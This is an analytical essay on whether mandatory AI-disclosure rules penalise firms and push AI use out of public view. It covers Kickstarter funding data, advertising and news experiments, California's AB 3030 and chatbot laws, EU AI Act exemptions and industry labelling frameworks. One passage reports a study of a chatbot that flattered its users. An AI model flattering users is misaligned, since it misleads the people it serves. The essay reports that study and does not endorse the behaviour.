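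The experiment is good evidence that people will use a simple quality score when it appears where they make a decision. It is weaker evidence about AI labels as the law now defines them, because every participant already knew that the systems were AI. It also tests only the buyers' part of the argument that disclosure makes firms behave better. Erlei and colleagues fixed the prices and the sellers' behaviour, so no seller could improve a low-quality system, withdraw it or move it somewhere that required no score.

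### When buyers and firms can both use the information

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies 18 "targeted transparency" policies, which require organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose. When such a policy succeeds, a firm discloses a fact, buyers change their choices because of it, and the firm notices and improves its product. This happens only if the information is useful to buyers, reaches them when and where they decide, and is easy to understand. The firm's information about how buyers responded has to meet similar conditions.

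The hygiene grades of A, B or C that Los Angeles restaurants must post at the entrance meet all of these conditions. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, and restaurants soon notice if they lose customers. Of eight American policies that Fung and colleagues rated in detail, only these grades and corporate financial reporting scored high for both buyers and firms. Workplace chemical labels did badly. Workers understood only about 60% of the safety sheets in one study, and many had little hope of changing their jobs or the chemicals.

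By this standard, a notice in a retailer's chat window has a fair chance of working. It appears at the right moment and anyone can understand it. Its value depends on whether the customer has an alternative, which California's chatbot law provides by requiring access to a human agent. The retailer can count how many customers ask for a person after they see the notice, and whether fewer do so as the bot improves. An advertiser that labels a synthetic performer learns much less, because a fall in sales could be due to the label, the price or the weather. Fung and colleagues give the similar case of a cereal maker that blames a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content on the box.

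Firms can also respond by improving only what they have to report. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) acknowledge in *Targeting Transparency* that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Either response would comply with the disclosure rule but move risk to where nobody measures it. A retailer required to publish its chatbot's success rate could similarly send the hardest complaints to an email address and use the same model to answer them there. Better labels may therefore improve the AI that customers see and still push other AI use out of view.

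### The right to know

Some supporters of disclosure think people are entitled to know when they are dealing with AI, whether or not disclosure improves the product and even if it costs the seller money. On the expert panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review, Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M called transparency "an ethical obligation toward customers". Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity compared the risks of an AI tool to the side effects of a drug, which patients have a right to know.

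If this is right, a firm can't complain about the disclosure penalty itself, since it loses only sales that depended on customers not knowing something that mattered to them. The customers Castro's electrician loses, for example, would rather not have dealt with AI.

The argument from rights affects what lawmakers should do if firms move their AI out of public view, though it doesn't imply that firms will keep it in view. Several panellists thought that customers should know when AI makes important decisions about them, as well as when they are talking to it. On that view, a retailer that moves its model from the chat to complaint ranking may owe customers a notice in both places, which is a reason to extend the rule to the ranking system rather than repeal it.

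The scope of such a right is unclear. Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq told the panel that no good definition separates AI from other software, so firms may not know when they must disclose. Carrier's comparison also supports a different label from the one most laws require, because a drug leaflet lists side effects, while a notice reading "AI was used" lists no risks.

### If hardly anyone reads the notice

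In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes in three American states that require someone to give standard information to someone else, surveyed research on whether such rules work, and concluded that they regularly fail. For these rules to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, firms have to present them properly, and people have to read, understand and use them, often while making an unfamiliar choice such as a mortgage or cancer surgery. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can help people, but they object to the standard notice as a method of regulation and think failure is inherent in it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

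If they are right about AI notices, the disclosure penalty and displacement should both be small. In the extended version of Wu and colleagues' model, creators move AI into the background only when a label lowers the value of their work by more than about 35%. Suppose all of a poet's readers would consider an AI poem worthless, but only 20% of them read labels. The label then lowers the poem's value by 20%, which is below the threshold, so the poet does best to keep using AI and label the poem. If no more than about a third of the audience reads labels, no creator in the model moves AI into the background, however much the audience dislikes AI.

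Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that mandated disclosure can displace better regulation. A legislature that has just passed an AI labelling law may feel less pressure to require records or inspections, which take more work and cost more. That would weaken oversight even if no firm moved or hid its AI use.

However, their evidence comes largely from long, complicated disclosures, and an AI notice can be three words long. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overreach by ignoring many situations where disclosure seems to work. Erlei and colleagues' participants did use the accuracy scores, though they had passed a comprehension test and had money at stake. Short notices may also lose their effect as they become more common. Rainer Hoffmann of the German energy company EnBW told the MIT Sloan panel that AI disclosures could end up like privacy statements, "seldom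 read and often ignored".

A few determined readers may be enough to change what a firm does. American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. According to Fung and colleagues, few borrowers look at the data, but community groups and regulators have used them to show racial discrimination and press banks to change. Journalists and competitors could use AI labels in the same way. Disclosure might then do almost no harm to the average firm but a great deal to one that attracted their attention.

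Firms may also act before anyone reads what they disclose. Weil and colleagues report that when a law made chemical companies disclose their toxic pollution, some reduced it before the public or the press responded. Some executives said that having to sign the reports made them pay attention to their company's total pollution for the first time. This is probably the best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because it means an unread disclosure can still improve what a firm does.

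But a disclosure can cause displacement even if nobody reads it. A manager who expects an AI notice to put customers off may take the bot down before any customer has seen the notice. Managers at first respond to the penalty they expect, which may be much larger than the real one. Whether a mistaken fear lasts depends on how easily firms can correct it. The senders in Jin and colleagues' game judged their audience well on average, and a retailer has better ways to learn how its customers will react. Until California's disclosure duty begins in January 2027, the retailer can show the notice in half of its chats and compare how many customers leave with and without it.

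## The case that the result depends on what triggers the duty and who is told

On this third view, whether disclosure rules push AI out of public view depends on which uses require a notice, and lawmakers can change the result by changing what triggers one. A retailer has a reason to replace its chatbot with a complaint-ranking system only because the law requires a notice when AI talks with customers. If the law instead required a notice whenever AI affected how long a customer waits for help, the ranking system would need one and a chatbot that only gave out opening hours would not. The retailer would then have a reason to use its AI where every customer can see it.

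### Three triggers and how firms can avoid them

Lawmakers can require disclosure when AI interacts with a customer, when it could deceive an audience, or when it influences a consequential decision, such as whether someone keeps a job. The table applies each trigger to five ways the retailer might use AI.

| Use of AI | Contact | Deception | Consequential decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a human name | Yes | Yes | No |
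| Drafting replies that an employee sends | No | Arguably | No |
| Ranking complaints | No | No | Only if a delay counts |
| Generating a flattering picture of a sofa | No | Yes | No |
| Scoring warehouse staff for dismissal | No | No | Yes, unless a manager's role exempts it |

Contact is the easiest trigger to check, since anyone can open the chat window, but a firm can avoid it by having an employee send what the model writes. The firm may still owe a notice under another trigger. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose website has an AI adviser that talks to clients and judges their stress from their faces and voices. If the firm replaced the AI adviser with a human but kept the stress analysis, it would still have to tell clients about the analysis, because that duty depends on exposure to the system rather than conversation.

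The best argument for a deception trigger is that the easiest way to avoid the label is often to stop deceiving people. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July, a generated picture of a product is a deepfake if it misleads people about the product, for instance by making it look better than it is. A picture of a real car against generated scenery is not a deepfake, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead anyone about the car. A furniture seller can therefore avoid the label by photographing the real sofa and generating only the room. The seller still uses AI, but buyers now see the sofa they would get.

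A deception trigger also excludes many uses of AI. Under the guidelines, a cheese advertisement with talking mice needs no label, and neither does most advertising copy, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability. The trigger doesn't cover the complaint ranking either, because the ranking shows customers nothing that could deceive them.

A decision trigger would cover the scoring of warehouse staff, but a firm can try to avoid it by leaving the formal decision to a person. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines a similar exemption from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. Under Article 6(3)(c), a system can be exempt if it is not meant to override or influence a judgement that a person has already made, unless someone properly reviews the result. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and no authority checks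 beforehand. The criteria also set no standard for what the person has to do. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), so a recruiter who ranks applicants and then sees the software's ranking may change their own to match. It would be hard to prove afterwards that the software had no influence.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for a similar reason in *Humanwashing*. They argue that people use it to imply that an AI decision system is safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a product seem environmentally friendly, and that it doesn't suit the decision systems now in common use. If a law exempts any system with a person in the loop, a firm can qualify for the exemption by paying someone to click "approve".

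### Exemptions for AI output that a person has reviewed

Exempting reviewed work from labeling can make the label more useful. If firms apply the exemption honestly, a message marked "generated by AI" is one that nobody checked, so readers have good reason to be careful with it. But a firm may be able to drop the label after a very poor review.

Under California's AB 3030, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, whether patients are told about AI use can depend on who reviewed the message. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices must put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, according to Wrigley (2024, *California AB 3030*). The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills. It also exempts any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Having a receptionist send the message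 does not meet that condition, so the law is harder to avoid than the EU's chatbot rule. Legislators seem to have added the exemption late, since the Medical Board of California (2024) listed it among recent amendments that August.

The exemption does not define what counts as a review. Suppose a clinician takes four minutes to write a reply, three minutes to check an AI draft properly and ten seconds to glance at one. Over 100 messages, proper checking saves 100 minutes, while glancing saves more than six hours. Either way, the patient gets a message without a disclaimer. Carolyn Metnick, a healthcare lawyer, advises providers to make sure review does not become a "rubber stamp", and notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

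So far, clinicians appear to take more care than this arithmetic suggests. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 American studies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used no more than about 20% of the drafts on average. In one pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing, and in another, clinicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, in the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City.

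They had reason to be careful. Hu and colleagues cover one simulation, using 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI-drafted replies posed a risk of severe harm or death. Researchers who compared AI replies with 146,000 real conversations found that the AI often wrote too much and failed to ask follow-up questions, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

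But these habits may not last. The New York logs end in August 2024, a month before AB 3030 became law, and the pilots used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. As drafts improve, clinicians will find fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that requiring a person to approve every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping" as the volume grows. It cites findings that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and that dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

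Patients can't enforce the rule themselves. In one of the pilots, they could not tell whether a person or an AI had written 76% of the messages. An inspector might do better, since the logs that the New York researchers used would probably also show which clinicians approve long replies within seconds. A facility that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires more. It exempts text on matters of public interest from disclosure only if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's guidelines define review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge, and require it to include fact-checking. A spelling check doesn't count, nor does a second AI's review followed by a quick look from an editor. The exemption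 lapses if AI changes the substance after the editor has signed off. Publishers must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

Companies outside the media that sign the EU's code of practice must also document their review procedures and the resources they commit to them, as Lewis Silkin explains. For these companies, the exemption replaces a label for consumers with a record for regulators. A listed company can publish an AI-written sustainability report without a label if its compliance staff have reviewed it. Investors won't know that AI wrote the report, but an authority can ask for evidence of the review. The exemption should therefore lead companies that expect such a request to carry out real reviews.

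Steam, Valve's PC games store, narrowed its disclosure rule in January 2026 without asking for any review. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now must disclose AI-generated material made in advance only if they use it in marketing or if it "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Under the form's wording, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus of this section". Valve's *Content Survey*, an undated guidance page, still lists code among the AI content to disclose, so a cautious studio might report its coding tools anyway.

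The change has a sensible purpose. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a rival store, wants stores to drop AI labels because he thinks AI will be used in nearly all future games. If he is right, a label covering every tool would soon appear on almost every game and would not help players choose. But some players object to AI because it takes work from artists, and they may care about concept art as much as finished art. A studio can now generate its concept art, have an artist redraw it and presumably disclose nothing. Those players lose that information without getting any extra checking in return.

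### The advertising industry's narrower labels

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade body, published a voluntary framework in January 2026 that combines a deception trigger with wider record-keeping (IAB, 2026). The framework asks advertisers to label AI content only if it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by a person. A photorealistic AI influencer needs a label, but an animated gecko does not. Advertising text is mostly exempt.

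The records cover much more than the labels. Every advertisement made with AI should carry embedded data on which tool the advertiser used, what the tool did, whether the advertiser thought a label necessary and whether it applied one. Regulators may ask to see this data. An advertiser that photographs its handbag and generates only the street behind it needs no label, but it still leaves a record of the generated street. However, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%*, the data can disappear when someone re-saves, compresses or screenshots the file.

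IAB's members have a financial interest in narrow labelling rules. The second version of IAB's disclosure rules, published in August, cites a study in which disclosing AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by almost a third. In it, IAB argues that labels on harmless uses penalise "advertisers without protecting consumers" (quoted in MediaPost's *IAB*). PPC Land reports a survey in which 72% of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17% thought that every use of AI needed disclosing. When the first version came out, MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* remarked that cynics might see the rules as a way to head off stricter regulation.

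This interest may have affected some of the details. A digital copy of a living celebrity can endorse a drink without a label if the celebrity has agreed, on the theory that viewers know endorsements are paid. EU law has no such exemption. A hotel can remove tourists from footage of its property without a label, though some customers might want to know how crowded it is. Advertisers also decide whether their own ads need a label, and AdExchanger's *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point* notes that the framework doesn't address how difficult that judgement can be. Still, the European Commission, which doesn't share the industry's commercial interest, treats generated backgrounds in much the same way.

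### Rules that leave less to gain from moving AI

If a firm had to keep records for regulators of every significant use of AI, moving a model out of the chat window would hide it from customers but not from regulators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a person cannot approve every step an AI agent takes in a long task, so reviewers need a record of its actions as well as its predictions. The retailer would therefore need to log which complaints the system put last and how long those customers waited. An accuracy score alone would not show that customers with broken boilers had waited a week.

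Labels could also describe what AI did. IAB's first version preferred plain descriptions such as "AI-generated spokesperson", and allowed an icon only where text would seriously weaken the advertisement. The second version accepts either a sparkle icon or the words "AI-generated", both of which are less informative. In The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, Tracy Adams of the Advertising Research Foundation describes a survey that asked 1,245 Americans what they most wanted companies to disclose. Some 72% chose how companies use their data, 60% chose whether AI makes automated decisions, and 51% chose whether advertising uses AI. A retailer that could write "AI drafts our replies and our staff check them" might also get some credit for the checking, which would give the retailer a reason to check well.

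Both kinds of disclosure depend on checks that make it risky not to disclose. The EU's code of practice encourages deployers to let researchers, fact-checkers and others report missing labels, and those that sign it must follow up on reports "without undue delay". Valve compares developers' answers with the game before release. If a game generates content while people play, the developer must also tell Valve how it will prevent illegal content.

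These checks work mainly on material that outsiders can examine. Without records of AI use, better detection could therefore push more of that use into back-office work, because hiding it in public material would become riskier while back-office use would be no more likely to be discovered than before.

### Cost, secrecy, staffing and the public's knowledge

Keeping records costs money, and IAB warns that overly broad disclosure duties can raise costs and disrupt work while giving people little useful information. Even its own voluntary scheme asks firms to appoint someone to lead on disclosure within 60 days, and the second version allows two years for the full programme. That version cites a Cadbury campaign that produced 130,000 AI videos for local businesses in India, far too many to label by hand. An electrician who uses AI to answer customers probably can't automate the work as a large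 advertiser can. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, but a large retailer might then hire a small contractor to rank its complaints to avoid the duty.

Firms may also worry about revealing trade secrets. A detailed account of how the retailer ranks complaints could show competitors which customers it most wants to keep. Giving the account only to a regulator reduces this risk, but the firm must then trust the regulator to keep it confidential. Lawmakers could ask for a log of results, which would reveal less than the model's design and probably be more useful to an inspector.

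The objection that regulators lack staff is harder to answer. Valve can compare developers' answers with their games because it reviews every game before sale, whereas a state attorney general may never see a given advertisement or ranking system. If nobody opens the records, they could fail as Ben-Shahar and Schneider say consumer notices do. Random inspections with large fines might be enough, but regulators would still need staff to carry them out.

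Even a well-staffed regulator would not give the public the disclosure many people say they want. In the survey that Adams describes, 85% said companies should have to disclose when they use AI. Labelling only some advertisements can also make people more likely to take the others for real, which IAB calls the "implied-truth effect". That would help the hotel that removed the tourists. Members of the public also sometimes notice what officials miss, as when shoppers spotted J.Crew's generated photographs. A customer who never learns that software put a complaint last has no reason to ask a regulator to look at the log.

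## Do buyers punish disclosed AI, and does the penalty last?

In the extended version of Wu and colleagues' model, a label pushes creators into background use only if it removes more than about 35% of the value of their AI work. This threshold is a rough guide, but it helps distinguish a label that cuts a firm's sales by 5%, which few firms would reorganise their work to avoid, from one that cuts them by half.

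### Funding on Kickstarter

On Kickstarter, people pledge money to unfinished creative projects. On 29 August 2023, the site began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI, and it displays their answers on each project's page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. It counted the 14.9% of projects whose title or description contained any of about 130 keywords, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", as AI-related. It used difference-in-differences to compare the change in these projects after the rule with the change in all the others.

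Relative to other projects, funding for AI-related projects fell by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. They also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal. Before the rule, they raised about 25% more than other projects in the same category with similar goals, and afterwards they raised about 25% less.

The keywords identify projects that mention AI, whether or not they used it. A novel about a rogue AI would count as AI-related even if its author wrote it without using AI. Only 5.9% of the projects that ended after the rule carried an AI disclosure. Many of the AI-related projects without one may have had nothing to disclose, so the lack of a disclosure doesn't show that their creators were hiding something.

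The mismatch also makes the 39.8% hard to interpret, because it averages over projects with and without a label. Wang and Liang therefore ran a second analysis, matching projects that disclosed AI with similar projects from before the rule. In that analysis, the drop in funding was about 63%.

Neither analysis can fully separate the label's effect from everything else that happened to AI that year. If backers were already losing interest in AI, or if cheap tools brought in many weak AI projects, funding would have fallen without any rule. The two groups followed similar trends in the 12 months before the rule, so the decline probably didn't start earlier, but something else could have started at about the same time. Creators may also have changed which projects they launched. The true penalty could be well below or well above 40%.

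Among the later projects, the loss varied with the content of the disclosure. The table compares projects that disclosed AI with those that didn't, using percentages calculated from Wang and Liang's estimates.

| Feature of the disclosure | Funding gap without this feature | Funding gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the project's main output | −74% | −88% |
| Specific about how the creator used AI | −84% | −59% |
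| Personal and credible | −86% | −54% |
| Very enthusiastic tone | −71% | −84% |

These gaps are too large to be the effect of the label alone. A creator who writes a careless disclosure may also have made a careless project, and backers can see both. To isolate the effect of the wording, Wang and Liang ran four experiments in which people read about the same project with one of two versions of the disclosure. Participants then rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7. Willingness was 1.9 when the disclosure said AI did most of the work and 4.6 when it said AI did little. It was 4.8 for a specific disclosure and 3.2 for a vague one. People mostly thought a creator who relied heavily on AI was less competent. Each experiment had only about 80 participants, and nobody pledged money, but the results are in the same direction as the funding data.

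Kickstarter is mixed evidence for the argument that mandates lead people to hide their AI use. The penalty seems large enough to make some creators look for a way around the label. But creators have a reason to write a better disclosure instead if they can recover much of the loss by explaining clearly what the AI did.

### Sales calls, online shops and computer games

An older experiment on telephone sales found a much larger penalty. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a person. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the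 bot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to slightly below those of the inexperienced workers. Customers became curt and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and cared less about them, though it used the same script.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, and the customers who heard no disclosure seem to have taken the bot for a person. People who open a chat window today usually know what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbot labels, 98% of the participants who saw no label knew afterwards that they had talked with an AI. A notice can't harm a firm much by telling customers what they already know. However, California's AB 1609 covers only bots likely to pass for human, so its notice will appear in the chats where customers are least likely to know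 they are talking to a bot.

Newer field tests don't provide a figure to replace the 79.7%. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compared an AI sales agent with human staff on 100 websites over five months, but the two chat windows differed in both who answered and what they disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized experiments on seven uses of AI at an online retailer, the largest with up to 13 million subjects. Apart from a chatbot that answered questions before a sale, the AI worked mostly in the background, where few customers would have noticed it. The experiments measure how AI affects sales but don't show what would have happened if the retailer had told customers about it.

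*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is probably the most careful recent test involving purchases with real money. People designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. Other participants then stated the most they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version of it. The payment rules gave them no reason to overstate or understate this amount. Only some were told who had designed the game. The paper's three studies had 1,025 participants and no external funding.

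In the first study, people offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for games that people had designed. Across the studies that compared the two, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more when buyers didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is well within the range of chance. Buyers without a label could not tell the two kinds of game apart, so they had not worked out the designer on their own. Those who saw a label remembered it correctly for 92.8% of games.

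The experiment does not rule out a small penalty. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the loss could be up to about 7 cents, or 15% of the price of an AI game, which is less than half of the 35% yardstick. But the stakes were small and people played for only about a minute. All the games involved AI, so the label distinguished AI working alone from AI working with a person. Someone who objects to any use of AI would have disliked both.

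The evidence from Steam comes from real customers, but the comparisons are weaker. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for terms such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "soulless". The terms appeared at a rate of 22.3% for games with an AI label and 17.2% for games without one. The gap could easily be due to chance, partly because the comparison group had only 19 games. Also, a player who calls a game "lazy" may not be thinking of AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that some developers complain the label attracts bad reviews however little AI they used, but their complaints don't show how many sales they lost.

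### Experiments on trust and news

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the 13 experiments that critics of disclosure cite most often. In each one, participants had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news article about its own researchers' work. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

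These results are impressively consistent, but an 18% fall in trust doesn't mean that sales will fall by 18%. A client may trust a designer a little less and still hire them because they charge a good price. Surveys can also be a poor guide to what people buy, as they were with Vermont's labels on genetically modified food.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to behaviour, namely whether people signed up for a news site's newsletter after reading one of its articles. In the experiment, 2,870 British adults saw the same article from The Conversation, a site on which academics write, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. Each image appeared with or without a line stating its source.

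| Image | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the image was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, credited | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

On average, the label had no detectable effect on demand. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 8 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the sign-ups. But only half of the people who saw the labelled AI image said afterwards that it was AI-generated, and almost as many said the same of the real photograph. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right.

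Adena and colleagues conclude that readers punish what they believe to be AI. The direction of cause is less certain, because the researchers asked about the image after people had decided about the newsletter. Readers who already distrusted the site might have been more inclined to call its picture a fake. If the conclusion is correct, though, a publisher that avoids AI to escape the label will still lose some readers who wrongly suspect it of using AI. Having no label therefore helps it less than in Wu and colleagues' model, where viewers never suspect anyone.

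### Two studies of advertising with opposite results

Two industry studies of video advertisements reached opposite conclusions, and each result suits the organisation behind it. The first is from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make the advertisements that state disclaimer laws cover. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation made two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, one using AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions and one using no AI. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment.

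Approval fell sharply as soon as viewers saw the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". It fell even for the version made without AI, so the wording caused the drop, not anything visible in the film. A disclaimer that suggests manipulation is close to an accusation, so "AI helped make this video" should not be expected to have the same effect on a shampoo advertisement.

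MediaScience, a research company that also developed the AI video platform MediaPET.ai, ran the second study with that platform and the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University. According to TV Technology's *Study*, MediaScience tested four labels on 900 Americans: text in the first three seconds, text in seconds four to six, text throughout, and an icon throughout. None of the labels significantly changed which brand people chose, how much they liked the advertisement or how well made they thought it was, compared with an unlabelled advertisement.

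The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't fully support the company's advice that advertisers need not fear the label. If MediaScience divided its respondents evenly, each group had 180 people. A study with groups that small would often miss a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of people who chose the brand. The result makes a collapse in sales unlikely, but many advertisers would change their plans to avoid a much smaller loss.

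Researchers with less clear a stake in the answer report results in between. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *Transparency Without Trust* describes an experiment with 1,000 people in each of the United States, Britain and Germany. Half were told that the picture in an advertisement was a photograph and half that it was AI-generated. The second group liked it less and was less inclined to click, but the institute calls the effect small. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice analysed eight studies, including data from Meta, and found that disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the share of clicks lost is unknown.

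### What makes the penalty larger or smaller

The penalty depends on the product and on what people think they are paying for. Patil and Rice found a stronger effect for handmade goods and a weaker one when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. In the Nuremberg experiments, people minded AI less in advertisements for innovative, high-tech products. Disclosure should therefore hurt a retailer's complaint chat less than a Kickstarter art book, whose buyers are partly paying for the artist's time.

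Effort seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, readers thought a story had taken far less time to write when it carried an AI label. Those who thought it had taken less time also enjoyed it less. But the label did not consistently reduce enjoyment overall, and the study concludes that any penalty for short fiction is probably small. The readers who became less willing to recommend the labelled stories were mainly those who already disliked AI.

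The share of the work done by AI had a strong effect on Kickstarter but no detectable effect for the computer games. One possible reason is that Kickstarter backers pay for something they can't yet try, so they have to judge the creator, while the game buyers tested each game before making an offer. If so, the disclosure penalty should be smallest for products that customers can sample, and a free trial might help an AI product more than a carefully worded label would.

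The evidence conflicts on whether detailed disclosures work better. Specific disclosures did better on Kickstarter, but *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a one-line notice on a news article barely changed trust, while a detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version, according to the published summary. The results may differ because news readers don't wonder how an article was made until a detailed notice raises the question, whereas a Kickstarter backer who reads "we used AI" already wants to know what for.

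Mentioning human work does not always help. In a small pilot study described by MediaCat, young adults trusted advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* reports that Steam players also give developers no credit for disclosing AI audio when they can see signs of AI in the artwork.

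A plain notice may have no effect where people expect AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI did not change any of the measured opinions of it, while labels that warned of flattery slightly lowered trust in it. Lawmakers who want informative labels should therefore expect them to hurt firms more than plain notices do.

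In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, further than when people disclosed it themselves. This supports the assumption in Wu and colleagues' model that creators caught by the detector lose some of their audience's trust, but it doesn't make disclosure more profitable than concealment. If disclosure reduced customers' trust in a firm by 18% and exposure reduced it by 36%, concealment would still lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below one half. In *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, an essay on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann also think that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if someone enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors.

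### Whether the penalty fades as AI spreads

None of these studies repeats the same experiment every year with the same label and a similar group of people, which would be the simplest way to find out whether the penalty lasts. Several recent studies found little or no penalty, but a computer game in 2026 differs from a sales call in 2019 in too many ways for the comparison to show a trend. Wang and Liang's data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether Kickstarter's backers have become more accepting since then.

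Comparisons between people who are more and less familiar with the technology give some reason to expect the penalty to fade. In Luo and colleagues' sales calls, prior experience with AI reduced the penalty. In the political study, viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust after seeing the disclaimer. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, which tested computer-generated social media personalities in a large field experiment, found that the negative effects reversed among people who had dealt with such characters before. These people engaged more with highly realistic characters with a disclosure than with less human-looking ones.

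Schilke and Reimann, however, found that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Another problem with all such comparisons is that early users of AI chose to use it, probably because they liked it. Someone whose employer makes them use AI in 2027 may become just as familiar with it without becoming fonder of it.

The reasons for the penalty may be a better guide to whether it will last. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, uses a survey of written answers and a further experiment to trace the loss of trust to three impressions: that using AI is not the normal way to do the job, that the person is not committed to the work, and that the result is not authentically theirs. The first should weaken as AI use becomes normal. The other two might last much longer, just as many people still value a handwritten birthday card more than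 a printed one, even though printed cards have been sold for well over a century.

The penalty may also shrink once nearly everything has a label, as might happen on Steam if Sweeney is right about the spread of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people trust AI-written text less when they believe that only some of the content around it is AI-made, so they might penalize it less if they came to assume that all of it was. About a fifth of Steam's new releases in 2025 disclosed generative AI, and *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate that games with a disclosure have grossed a combined $660 million. Nobody knows how much more they would have sold without the label. The same paper found lower review scores for these games, but it warns against blaming the label because its comparison group contained only well-reviewed games.

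Even a lasting penalty would matter less if AI work kept improving. In the extended model, if AI work were 40% better than human work instead of 20%, the yardstick would rise from 35% to 44%. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study already preferred the AI's games to those of professional designers, and still did after seeing the label.

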